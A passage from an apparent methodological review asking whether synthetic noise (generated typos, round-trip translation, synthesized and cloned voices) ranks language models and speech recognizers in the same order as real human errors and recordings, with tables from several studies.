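For the synthetic speech test, Google's text-to-speech engine read the questions aloud and Google's speech recognizer transcribed them. For the natural test, three people recorded the questions and the same recognizer transcribed the recordings.

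For the synthetic translation test, a program translated each question from English into German and back, to imitate a German speaker whose question passes through a translation engine. For the natural test, professional translators translated the questions into ten languages, and Google Translate turned them back into English. People therefore wrote the German versions in the natural test, but they were translating English questions rather than asking their own.

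The typing tests are the neighbouring-key generator and the retyped questions described earlier.

The four models date from 2017 to 2019 and were trained on clean questions. BiDAF is the oldest and simplest. BiDAF-ELMo adds word representations from a pretrained language model. BERT is a pretrained transformer, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one.

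| Model | Clean | Speech, synthetic | Speech, natural | Translation, synthetic | Translation, natural | Typing, synthetic | Typing, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 66.4 | 57.6 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 73.3 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 77.0 | 83.4 |

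(The translation columns are for German.)

RoBERTa ranks first on all six noisy tests, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF. Kendall's tau between the synthetic-noise and natural-noise rankings is therefore 1 for every interface. On the clean test, BERT beats RoBERTa by a quarter of a point, so the clean ranking agrees with the noisy ones on five of the six pairs of models, for a tau of 0.67. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic noise could be used in place of natural noise to choose a model, although they advise collecting natural data whenever possible.

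### What the synthetic tests got wrong

The same synthetic tests would have misled a team deciding which interface to fix. The next table shows the questions' word error rate against the originals and the average number of F1 points the four models lost.

| Interface | Word error rate, synthetic | Word error rate, natural | F1 lost, synthetic | F1 lost, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 17% | 31% | 5.3 | 13.9 |
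| Translation | 29% | 43% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Typing | 24% | 7% | 11.1 | 2.4 |

Typing noise appears to be the most harmful kind in the synthetic tests, but it is the least harmful in the natural ones. A team that relied on the synthetic scores would have bought a spellchecker to fix typing errors, even though its voice users were getting the worst answers.

The typing test was too hard because someone had set the error rate too high, and lowering it is easy. The speech test has no such setting. The synthetic voice speaks clearly, in an American accent that suits the recognizer, and it makes no background noise. (For translation, the word error rate says little, because it also counts harmless changes of wording.)

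Synthetic and natural speech noise also differ in kind. Recognizers usually leave out punctuation, and deleting it from the clean questions lowers BERT's score by 5.1 points. BERT loses 7.6 points on synthetic speech and 17.5 on natural speech, so missing punctuation could explain most of the synthetic loss but less than a third of the natural one. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT could answer only before they went through the speech interface, and found that 28% had become meaningless and 10% had lost a name. The synthetic speech test may largely have measured how well a model handles missing punctuation. RoBERTa happened to handle both missing punctuation and misheard words better.

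Changing the synthetic voice does little to close this gap. With eight voices, covering four accents and two genders, BERT scored between 70.6 and 77.4, and the four models ranked in the same order with every voice. When four people read the same sample of 100 questions, BERT scored between 33.0 and 67.3 depending on the speaker. RoBERTa came first and BERT second for every speaker, but BiDAF beat BiDAF-ELMo for three of the four. Those three reversals are probably due to chance, since the margins were at most 2.3 points on 100 questions and BiDAF-ELMo led by almost 5 points on the full set of human recordings. For the speaker whom the recognizer transcribed least accurately, all four models scored within 5 points of each other, because so many questions had become unanswerable that a better model helped little.

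Using a different recognizer from the product's can make a synthetic test less accurate than using the wrong voice would. On the same human recordings, BERT scored 67.1 with Google's recognizer and 43.6 with Kaldi, an open-source system that inserts a placeholder for words it doesn't know.

### How much four models can prove

The tau of 1 on all three interfaces is weaker evidence than it appears, because five of the six model pairs were easy to rank. Their clean scores differ by at least 3.4 points, and the clean test already orders them correctly. Only the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa can show whether the synthetic noise adds information beyond the clean test. A test that copied the clean order for the other five pairs and ordered these two models at random would reach a tau of 1 half the time. The three interfaces also aren't independent trials, because they share the same models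 and questions.

Sampling error matters for this pair as well. It is easier to judge on exact match, the share of answers that are completely right, because exact match is based on a count of questions. The table below gives RoBERTa's lead over BERT in questions out of 1,190. The last column gives the largest share of questions on which exactly one of the two models can be right without the 95% interval for RoBERTa's lead under natural noise including zero.

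| Test | Lead, synthetic | Lead, natural | Disagreement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 73 | 85 | Any |
| Typing | 39 | 21 | About 10% |
| Translation | 14 | 14 | About 4% |

BERT leads by five questions on the clean test, which is practically a tie, so the test failed to separate the models rather than ranking them wrongly.

The synthetic test succeeded on speech. Both leads are too large to be chance, no matter how the two models' mistakes overlap, so the order counts as preserved under the rule of Zhi and colleagues. The two models looked equal on clean text, but one led with synthetic voices, and it also led with human voices. The evidence from typing is weaker, because two models could easily disagree on more than a tenth of the questions. On translation, the exact-match leads are probably too small to distinguish from chance. Ravichander and colleagues provide some further support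 there. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on questions from all ten languages, and RoBERTa had the higher F1 in each, by 1.0 to 3.7 points.

The experiment also can't show that a generator needs to resemble its target. All six noisy tests rank the models in the same order, so the synthetic typing test predicts the ranking on human speech as well as the synthetic speech test does. RoBERTa handled every kind of error better than BERT, so any mixture of these errors would have favoured RoBERTa.

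Models with similar performance are harder to rank, and the appendix of the same paper compares seven of them, all variants of BERT: the plain model, two with a repair step that replaces unfamiliar words in the question with similar words from the passage, and four trained on synthetic noise. Tau between their synthetic and natural F1 scores is 0.52 for speech, 0 for typing and −0.05 for translation. The speech and translation values are approximate because one variant has identical synthetic scores for both, possibly a misprint. In the typing tests, 10 of the 21 pairs of variants keep their order, 10 reverse and one ties.

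These low values don't show that the synthetic tests failed. All seven variants score within 1.1 points of each other on natural translation noise, so their natural order is largely due to chance. Some variants also have an advantage from training on the same kind of noise as the test, which is unrelated to how realistic that noise is. Still, a team choosing among models this close could not have relied on the synthetic order, and the perfect agreement among the four original models would not have revealed this problem.

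### Spoken questions for a search system

In *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) tested how well retrievers find the passage containing the answer to a spoken question, which has to happen before a system can extract the answer. The questions came from Google's search logs and the passages from Wikipedia.

As in *NoiseQA*, Google's text-to-speech engine produced the synthetic recordings in an American accent. The recognizer was wav2vec 2.0. For the natural test, four people with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents recorded 700 questions between them. They skipped any question with a word they couldn't pronounce, which probably removed some of the hardest names. Their recordings still had an average word error rate of 40%, compared with 21% for the synthetic voice on the full question set.

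Sidiropoulos and colleagues compared three versions of a dense retriever, which turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and finds the passages closest to each question. One was trained only on clean questions, one also on questions with synthetic typos, and one also on questions turned into synthetic speech and transcribed by a speech recognizer. Each score is the percentage of questions for which the answer appears in the top 5 or top 100 passages.

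| Extra training | Top 5, synthetic | Top 5, natural | Top 100, synthetic | Top 100, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 16.6 | 65.9 | 42.5 |
| Typos | 46.9 | 24.8 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Synthesized speech | 55.4 | 30.0 | 77.8 | 55.7 |

The synthetic scores are far too high. The plain retriever finds the answer in its top five passages more than twice as often with the synthetic voice as with human speakers. But the models rank in the same order with either kind of speech, at both cut-offs and for the top 20. With human speakers, the smallest lead in the top five is 5.2 points, which is very likely more than chance with 700 questions.

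Clean questions also would not have revealed this order. On the full clean test set, the three versions are within 1.3 points of each other in the top five, and the one with typo training is narrowly first. As with BERT and RoBERTa, the synthetic speech separated models that had looked equal.

Two tests would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six, though, and these three models differ only in their training. The winner was trained on the output of a speech engine and a recognizer like those in the synthetic test, so its lead there was partly expected. Its lead over the typo-trained version shrank from 8.5 points on synthetic speech to 5.2 on human speech. A rival that was 6 points better on human voices for some unrelated reason could have overtaken it without any change in the synthetic results.

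The study did include a quite different retriever, BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question, so a misheard name hurts it directly. With the synthetic voice, its top-five score fell from 40.9 to 23.3, while the plain dense retriever's fell from 66.3 to 41.9. Sidiropoulos and colleagues did not test BM25 on the human recordings, so the study lacks a comparison between two different designs, where a change in ranking would be most plausible.

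### Misspellings and current language models

The models in these two studies are much weaker than the language models a team would choose among today. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer models on many kinds of faulty input, but none of those discussed below reports how well model rankings on generated typos agree with rankings on typos people made while entering the same prompts.

The nearest substitute is WikiTypo, a look-up table of misspellings. To build it, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, compared successive versions of Wikipedia pages and kept pairs in which the removed and added words differed by one letter. A program then inserted the misspellings into other texts, so the result counts as synthetic here.

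The team tested nine models from 2023 or earlier. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the English version, the misspellings lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.6 points, but all 36 pairs of models kept the order they had on clean text, including one pair only 0.3 points apart. Clean accuracy ranged from 74% to 91%, so most pairs were unlikely to switch order. For this panel and task, a synthetic typo test could at best have matched the ranking that the clean scores already gave.

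Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, applied the same misspellings to mathematics questions, and also tested random punctuation at three rates and typos aimed at the words that matter most for the answer. They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The WikiTypo misspellings lowered average accuracy the most, by about 8%. The targeted typos lowered it only slightly more than the lightest punctuation noise did. Sampling up to 25 answers from a model and taking the most common one raised accuracy under every kind of noise, but the misspellings remained the most harmful.

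That result seems to show that human errors are the harder test, but WikiTypo includes both spelling mistakes and edits that changed one correct word into another one letter away. In one example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, the German "hören" (to hear) becomes "hörten" (heard). Zhao and colleagues point out that such entries change the word's meaning. In a mathematics question, this can change the problem, and a wrong answer is then weak evidence of how well the model handles typos.

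Alavi and colleagues describe the ranking of models only broadly. The largest Gemma and Qwen models stayed near the top under every kind of noise, and the older Llama 3.1 and Mistral models gained most from additional samples. This is consistent with the earlier results for models separated by wide gaps, but it doesn't settle whether closely matched models keep the same order under both kinds of noise.

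Other comparisons use a single model, so they can show how scores differ but not whether a ranking of models holds. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model mathematics questions with typos from their keyboard-based generator and with WikiTypo misspellings. When 10% of the words had errors, the model scored 53.8 on the generated typos and 53.3 on the misspellings. At 70%, it scored 38.8 and 16.4. Generated typos can therefore give scores close to those on natural misspellings at a realistic error rate but far from them in a stress test. The lower rate is the relevant one for choosing a model, since people rarely misspell 70% of their words.

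*Unsure but Certain* (2026) found an even larger gap in scores with a language model that gradually refines its text instead of writing it word by word. On 400 school mathematics problems, the model got 37% right when a program transposed letters and 76.5% with human misspellings. The collection of human misspellings contained no numerals, so the quantities in each problem stayed intact.

The same experiment, mainly a study of how to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, also compares two methods of doing this. Each method is scored by the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A new method that reads confidence from the model's internal state raised this probability from 0.575 to 0.665 under synthetic noise and from 0.633 to 0.781 under human misspellings. Although this is only one pair of methods, the new one scored higher under both kinds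 of noise, even with a difference of almost 40 points in accuracy between them.

Edits that people made to a text in context are available for passages, though not for questions. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the Wikipedia passages in reading tests with other versions from the pages' edit histories, which keeps every change in the sentence where someone made it. Most of the changes are not errors. Copy editing and added detail were the most common, and deliberate vandalism sometimes even helped a model find the answer. The sixteen BERT-like models tested lost at most about 1.5% of their F1 overall. Whether an edit did harm depended mostly on where it fell. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that every model still got right, but in only 34.5% of those that at least one model now got wrong. A program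 that scatters errors evenly over a passage would reproduce that pattern only by chance.

### Tests with generated errors only

Much of the recent work on newer models tests only synthetic noise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models on Japanese questions with program-generated errors. Japanese typists enter words in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so a single slip can change a whole word. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces a meaningless string. Swapped and replaced letters hurt performance most, while picking the wrong word among several that sound alike did little harm.

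Mibayashi and Ohshima note that existing collections of real Japanese typos are meant for spelling correction and don't suit a test like this. The generator imitates the conversion step, but nobody has yet checked whether the eleven models rank in the same order on its typos as on those made by Japanese typists.

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) put errors into the instruction but not into the text to be translated. They compared random letter changes with errors modelled on those of language learners and hurried users. For the same amount of change to the prompt, random letter changes did the most damage on average. The wording of the instruction mattered more than most realistic errors, and the best wording for one of the six models could be the worst for another. A team that ranks models with a single prompt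 may therefore get a ranking that depends more on the prompt's wording than on the typos.

Stronger models are still sensitive to synthetic noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that commercial models lost about as many points to generated changes in their prompts as open models did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy when the benchmark altered words or added context, but it was fairly robust to padding around the prompt. Paraphrases by a language model did less harm and sometimes raised the scores of open models. These results show that noise can still change scores enough to affect how closely matched models rank, but they don't show that human errors would change scores in the same direction.

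### Language models that listen

Some language models take speech without a separate recognizer, and studies of these models more often include human recordings. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) had three people read 100 mathematics questions that a speech engine had also read. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview scored 95.0% with the synthetic voice and averaged 95.7% with the human readers, while Qwen2-Audio averaged 49.0% with the human readers. The gap between the two models is so wide that hardly any choice of voice could have reversed their ranking.

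*TELEVAL* (2025) compared five models on human and synthesized versions of the same Chinese small talk and found that the type of voice made little difference. It does not call the two equivalent, because it compared them only on small talk. In *VoxMind* (2026), a spoken assistant scored about 7 points lower on human recordings of 150 requests than on synthesized ones. However, speakers had been asked to include stutters, hesitations or background noise in 60 of the human recordings, so the size of the gap depends on that choice.

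*SCENEBench* (2026) is the only one of these to compare model rankings directly. It tests whether models understand background sounds, the position of a noise and speech that mixes languages. On average across the tasks, models that did well on synthetic audio also tended to do well on human recordings, but the rankings on individual tasks differed. The synthetic ranking may therefore be more reliable for choosing a generally capable model than for choosing one for a single task, such as following speakers who switch languages.

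The missing comparison for typed questions would not be hard to start, because Ravichander and colleagues have released both their retyped and synthetic questions, and anyone can run current models on them. The set is probably too small to distinguish the best models, because human typing errors are mild and lowered even the 2019 models' scores by less than 3 points. If two models disagree on 5% of the questions, the test set needs about 1,900 questions for the confidence interval around a one-point lead to exclude zero.

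## Speech experiments that replace recordings with synthesized voices

The comparison missing for typed questions has been made for speech recognizers. The recognizers are ranked by word error rate, and a synthesized voice replaces the human reader. Tuncer and colleagues ran an unusually detailed experiment of this kind on Turkish. As described earlier, they set pass marks for agreement in ranking, error rates, difficult sentences and calibration before computing any results. They then changed the synthetic voice one property at a time to find out which property of a human recording each kind of agreement depends on.

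### From a stock voice to a copy of the speaker

The main material is 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice. For each one, the speech engine XTTS-v2 read the same sentence in several versions, most of them closer to the original than the last:

1. a stock voice, one of four built into the engine
2. the built-in voice closest in pitch to the real speaker
3. a clone, for which the engine imitates the real speaker from a recording of another sentence
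4. the clone with the original recording's channel, meaning its balance of frequencies, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression
5. the clone with that channel and the original speaking rate

Tuncer and colleagues also added the channel to the stock voice without cloning, which separates the effect of the speaker from that of the room and equipment. They made an "oracle" clone from the same recording it was meant to replace, to show the best result cloning could achieve. They repeated the main steps with two other engines, Chatterbox and VoxCPM2.

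The Common Voice files don't identify the speakers, so a speaker-recognition program matched each recording with the most similar voice reading a different sentence. The matches seem sound, since the gender labels agreed in all 265 cases where both recordings had one.

Tuncer and colleagues ran most of the experiments on six speech recognizers, including a tiny, a medium and a large Whisper, and used the full panel of 19 as a check. All 19 are freely available, and 11 are versions of Whisper.

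### How many recordings a synthetic set is worth

Besides the four kinds of agreement, Tuncer and colleagues report a single number, the worth of a synthetic test set. It is the number of randomly drawn human recordings that would estimate a recognizer's true error rate equally well. Let W be a recognizer's WER on all the human recordings, W(S) its WER on the synthetic set S, and Ŵ(n) its WER on n human recordings drawn at random. The worth of S is the n for which

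E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

averaged over the recognizers. Suppose the true WER is 20% and the synthetic set gives 26%. If random samples of ten human recordings also miss by 6 points on average, the synthetic set is worth ten recordings, even if it contains 507. The typical error of a random sample shrinks roughly with the square root of its size, so halving the miss makes a set worth about four times as much.

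By this measure, even the 507 human recordings are worth only 251 with six recognizers, because Tuncer and colleagues chose them for their speaker matches rather than at random. The estimates are also imprecise. The best synthetic set is worth 122, with a 95% interval from 49 to 239.

Worth is defined by one recognizer's error rate at a time, so it does not measure whether two recognizers are ranked correctly.

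### Nearly the right order from the wrong error rates

The next table gives the results for all 19 recognizers. The miss is the average absolute difference between synthetic and human WER, in points. Sentence agreement is the rank correlation between each sentence's difficulty in the synthetic version and in the human version.

| Engine and voice | Tau | Miss | Sentence agreement | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
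| XTTS, stock | 0.80 | 5.3 | 0.40 | 10 |
| XTTS, stock with channel | 0.86 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 43 |
| XTTS, clone | 0.91 | 2.5 | 0.48 | 60 |
| XTTS, clone with channel | 0.90 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 22 |
| Chatterbox, stock | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, stock with channel | 0.90 | 5.1 | 0.41 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 0.95 | 3.2 | 0.62 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone with channel | 0.91 | 1.9 | 0.58 | 70 |
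| VoxCPM2, stock | 0.78 | 13.4 | 0.56 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2, stock with channel | 0.80 | 11.5 | 0.55 | 3 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 0.85 | 9.3 | 0.65 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2, clone with channel | 0.84 | 6.5 | 0.61 | 8 |

VoxCPM2's stock voice misses the true error rate by 13.4 points, making it about as accurate as an estimate from two real recordings. It still orders about 152 of the 171 pairs of recognizers as the human recordings do, for a rank correlation just short of the 0.80 pass mark. Two real recordings would be unlikely to rank the 19 recognizers as well, because many would tie. VoxCPM2's speech is much easier to transcribe than the real recordings, but most of the reduction in error must be shared across recognizers, because their order mostly holds. The 19 or so reversed pairs come from differences in how much each recognizer benefits.

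A synthetic set with a higher worth can rank recognizers less accurately. Chatterbox's stock voice is worth 66 recordings and its clone only 23, but the clone has the highest tau in the table, 0.95 against 0.90 for the stock voice. That difference is four or five pairs, so it may be chance. Still, a team choosing a recognizer has no reason to prefer the set with the higher worth.

Calibration can't help this team either. Any rising regression line leaves the recognizers in their synthetic order, so a reversed pair stays reversed.

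With the panel of six recognizers, tau was 1.00 for every Chatterbox voice on the Common Voice sentences, even the stock voice with channel noise, whose error rate was off by 5.1 points. With all 19 recognizers, the same voices reversed between four and nine pairs. The panel of six contains models that are easy to tell apart, such as a tiny and a large Whisper, whereas the full panel includes closely related ones.

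Tuncer and colleagues repeated the Chatterbox experiment with the same six recognizers on VoxForge, another collection of Turkish sentences read by volunteers. Tau was 0.73 for the stock voice, with or without the channel, and for the clone without the channel. Adding the channel to the clone raised tau to 0.87. Six recognizers form only 15 pairs, so this increase means that the number of reversed pairs fell from two to one. The two recognizers in the pair that changed had similar scores.

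These results agree with an earlier Turkish study by some of the same researchers. According to Tuncer and colleagues' summary, that study tested synthetic sets from nine speech engines and found that they preserved the recognizers' rankings, although no set provided more information than 31 recordings would.

### What the clone and the channel each repaired

Cloning mainly improved agreement on which sentences are hard. With six recognizers, it raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for Chatterbox and from 0.50 to 0.62 for VoxCPM2. On VoxForge, where recording sessions identify the speakers, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.50. The gain for XTTS, from 0.38 to 0.44, was too small to distinguish from chance, but its clones also resembled their speakers least. The XTTS oracle clones sounded more like the speakers and reached 0.51, a clear gain over the stock voice. Matching only the pitch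 did not improve sentence agreement and made the error rates worse.

The recording channel mainly changed the overall error level. Recognizers' error rates were 5.7 points lower on XTTS's stock voice than on the real speakers. Adding the channel shrank the average miss from 5.8 to 1.9 points and raised the worth from 9 to 45, but sentence agreement stayed about the same. The channel makes speech harder to recognize, so it helps only when the synthetic voice is too easy. Chatterbox's stock voice was already close to the real error level, and the channel made it too hard, so its worth fell from 56 to 26. On VoxForge, that voice was already harder than real speech, and the channel widened the gap.

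Generic noise has a similar effect. Speech from a fourth engine, Piper, was 8.6 points too easy. Adding standard background noise or room echo raised its value from 4 recordings to between 31 and 39, but lowered sentence agreement from 0.48 to about 0.40. The noise made the total number of errors more realistic but put more of them in the wrong sentences.

This is also how VoxCPM2 could have both the best sentence agreement and a very inaccurate error level. Suppose a recognizer gets three words wrong in one human recording and one wrong in another, but only one and none in the cloned versions. Three quarters of the errors are gone, but the rank correlation is unchanged because the first sentence is still harder. VoxCPM2's clones were the closest to the real speakers of the three engines, but with six recognizers their WER was 10.2 points too low. The channel reduced that gap to 6.9 points.

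Switching from the stock voice to the clone raised tau for all three engines, while adding the channel to the clone lowered it slightly each time. This suggests that repairing the error level doesn't matter most for ranking, even though the ranking is based on WER. These are changes of a few pairs, and the VoxForge results don't repeat the pattern. But the changes fit the earlier argument that a shift only matters for the order if it affects some models more than others. A recording channel makes speech harder for every recognizer, while a speaker's pronunciation may suit one better than another.

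Matching the speaking rate made the XTTS clones 13.5 points harder than real speech, perhaps because the engine's speed control damages the sound. Even without rate matching, none of the copies came very close to the originals sentence by sentence, partly because the engine reads a sentence differently each time. When XTTS produced the oracle clones again with a different random seed, the two synthetic versions agreed with each other at only 0.69.

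### Three recognizers in 22 languages

*2M-BELEBELE* (Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a much more negative conclusion about ranking. The researchers had paid people to record a reading-comprehension test in dozens of languages, and they wanted to know if synthesized speech could have replaced those recordings. They had the speech engine MMS read the sentences in FLEURS, an existing collection of recordings, and compared how three recognizers ranked on the recorded and synthesized versions. The recognizers were Whisper, SeamlessM4T and one also called MMS.

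The model ranking changed in 10 of the 22 languages, including French and Spanish. Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech may not be reliable for benchmarks even in languages with plenty of data.

Counting by language makes the result look worse than counting by pair, because one swapped pair is enough for a language to fail. Each of the ten languages that failed has exactly one, so the synthetic voice got 56 of 66 pairs right. The average tau is 0.70, not very far below the 0.78 of the worst Turkish set.

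The swapped pairs are mostly recognizers that perform similarly on human speech. The next table sorts all 66 pairs by the size of that difference.

| Difference in WER on human speech | Pairs | Order kept | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3.5 points | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| 3.5 points or less | 26 | 17 | 9 |

Only one pair of recognizers with a wide gap changed, in Swahili, where the MMS recognizer's 5.3-point lead became a tie at 19.0%. Tests with the synthetic voice ranked the close pairs correctly about two thirds of the time, only somewhat better than chance. The ranking for Turkish stayed the same, as in the experiments by Tuncer and colleagues, but two of the three Turkish pairs are more than 10 points apart.

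Some of the close pairs may have been too close for the human recordings to rank reliably. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the changes in ranking, because nine of the ten favour SeamlessM4T. The synthetic voice raised its WER by 4.2 points on average, compared with 6.1 for Whisper and 7.6 for MMS. In French, Whisper had a lower WER than SeamlessM4T on human speech (6.7% against 9.5%) but a higher one on synthetic speech (11.3% against 10.8%). Testing more sentences from the same engine would not have corrected this order.

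The recognizer with the same name as the engine lost the most, so these tests did not favour a model for being related to the engine. The tests were still biased, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the bias from the models' names. A team can find such a bias only by running at least some of its candidates on human speech.

### Failures that only the synthetic voice causes

A developer testing a single recognizer cares less about how recognizers rank than about whether its failures are genuine. In *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested five recognizers with four text-to-speech engines on about 22,000 English sentences that also had human recordings. They call a failure a false alarm if the recognizer transcribes the human recording correctly but gets the synthetic one wrong, and at least one other recognizer also gets the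 synthetic one wrong. The requirement that another recognizer fail too is meant to ensure that the synthetic voice caused the error.

For four of the recognizers, false alarms made up 21% to 34% of all synthetic test cases. Lau and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that developers tolerate at most 10%. The fifth recognizer, Vosk, had a rate of 13%, but only because it did so poorly on one of the two sets of human recordings that few of its failures there could count as false alarms.

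The number of false alarms depended heavily on the text-to-speech engine. Espeak caused them in 32% of cases and Google's engine in 17%. Five listeners rated Espeak's quality 1.6 out of 5 and Google's 4.6. Lau and colleagues listened to 500 false alarms and often heard sounds that the engine had barely pronounced. A faint "r" in "officers" led recognizers to write "offices", and "asked" became "ask". Other cases involved names with several pronunciations, or words that sound alike, such as "toll" and "tole".

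Their false-alarm rates can't tell a team whether the ranking is right, because they cover only one kind of disagreement. Suppose one counts the sentences in which a recognizer gets at least one word wrong. Let f be the share that fails only in the synthetic version and m the share that fails only in the human version. Then

synthetic failure rate − human failure rate = f − m

If false alarms (f) and missed failures (m) each make up 25% of cases, a test gives exactly the right failure rate, although at least a third of the failures it reports occur only with the synthetic voice. Two recognizers keep their order as long as f − m is about the same for both. In the Turkish experiment, XTTS's stock voice caused false alarms in 24% of cases, but recognizers made fewer errors on it overall than on the real speakers, so it must also have hidden many real failures.

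But f and m may differ across recognizers. A recognizer that relies heavily on context may restore the "r" in "officers" from the rest of the sentence, while one that follows the sound more closely will write "offices". An engine with unclear consonants would then favour the first recognizer, even if the second does better on human speech. Lau and colleagues report average WERs of 27% for synthetic and 10% for human speech, so such differences could be large. Their engines and recognizers date from 2023 or earlier, and newer voices are usually clearer, but a clear voice may instead hide errors, as VoxCPM2 shows.

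### Children's voices

The largest gaps in WER between synthetic and human speech are for children. For the WildASR benchmark, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, had a speech engine with a childlike voice read transcripts of children's English recordings. Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The engine imitated children's high pitch but not their hesitations and unsteady articulation. Tay and colleagues therefore used only human speakers in WildASR.

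Synthesized child speech can be harder to recognize than real child speech, as well as easier. *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results for Child Speech Synthesis* (2022) used an older engine and tested a recognizer trained on adults. The recognizer's WER was 15.3% on real children's speech and 25.6% on synthesized speech, though the comparison is small, with 120 recordings of each kind.

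Each of these comparisons uses a single recognizer, so neither can show whether a ranking would change. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) comes closer because it tests several recognizers, trained on different mixtures of real and synthesized children's speech. One trained on synthesized speech had a WER of 2.1% on a synthetic test and 16.4% on real children's speech. Adding real recordings to the training data lowered these to 1.9% and 9.2%. The two recognizers therefore scored almost the same on the synthetic test, although the first made nearly twice as many errors on real speech.

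The reverse also happened in the same experiments. On a second collection of children's speech, adding synthesized speech to the real training recordings lowered the synthetic WER from 3.8% to 2.6%, a difference well outside the margins of error. But on real children's speech, the two recognizers were practically tied, at 14.6% and 14.8%. Both results are extreme because some of the recognizers had been trained on voices like those in the test, which was not the case for the gap that Tay and colleagues found.

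WildASR suggests that substituting recordings of adults for missing recordings of children is no safer than substituting synthetic speech. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognizers on several groups of human speakers. On English with foreign accents, Scribe V1 came first with a WER of 2.2% and GPT-4o Transcribe second with 2.6%. On English-speaking children, they came sixth and last, at 29.3% and 29.4%. Tau between the two rankings is −0.05, so the ranking on accented adults predicted the ranking on children no better than chance. This estimate is rough, because some of the scores are close and seven recognizers form only 21 pairs. Still, every synthetic set in the Turkish experiment was a far better guide to the ranking on its own sentences, which suggests that recordings of the wrong people can be a worse substitute than synthetic speech.

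### Recognizers that know the benchmark

All of these comparisons treat the results on human recordings as correct. That assumption is safe for a team's own recordings, but less safe for a public test set that developers have spent years trying to do well on.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) examined 11 speech recognizers from a public leaderboard for signs that they had adapted to its test sets. Most of them, including several near the top, reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts or followed a test set's spelling conventions where two spellings sound the same. They largely stopped doing this when a generic synthetic voice read the same content.

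If a recognizer drops in the ranking when a synthetic voice replaces a public test set, the synthetic test may be the more accurate one, because the recognizer may have lost only an advantage that it would not have with real users. Losing such an advantage could have contributed to the ranking changes in *2M-BELEBELE*, although nobody has checked whether its three recognizers have one on FLEURS.

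*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for cloning. It cloned speakers from two public test sets, one of audiobooks and one of parliamentary speeches. Recognizers that favoured the official transcripts on the original recordings tended to do so on the clones too, but many did so less with a generic voice. Clones of new speakers, taken from more recent recordings of the same type, often produced results closer to the generic voice's. Apparently, something in the test speakers' voices was enough to trigger the learned preference for the official transcripts.

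A clone of a benchmark speaker can therefore agree better with the benchmark partly because it restores the recognizers' familiarity with that benchmark. Tuncer and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that one of their six main recognizers was trained on Common Voice. They point out that this does not apply to VoxForge, where cloning improved sentence agreement even more, so familiarity with Common Voice is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of cloning.

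Tuncer and colleagues recommend recording a small sample of real speech, cloning its speakers, and adding the recording channel only if the clones are still too easy. The findings on public test sets are a good reason to take that sample from the product's own users, whose voices the recognizers are unlikely to have learned. They also support testing the closest candidates on the sample itself, because synthetic voices most often misordered recognizers that performed similarly.

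## Correlation studies across many image models

Image researchers can compare many more models than the 19 recognizers in the Turkish experiment, because hundreds of trained image models are free to download. They usually score every model on a synthetic test and a real one, then calculate how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. The synthetic test is most often ImageNet-C or a test built the same way.

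Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs, producing 75 damaged copies of each picture. Three corruptions add random noise to the pixels. Four blur the picture, as a badly focused lens or a moving camera would. Snow, frost, fog and brightness imitate weather and light, and the other four are contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression. None of them requires knowing what the picture shows, so other researchers have applied the same 15 to other image collections.

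### Two opposite answers

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Most techniques for making models robust did not improve robustness to the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but still left a large gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on shifted ones.

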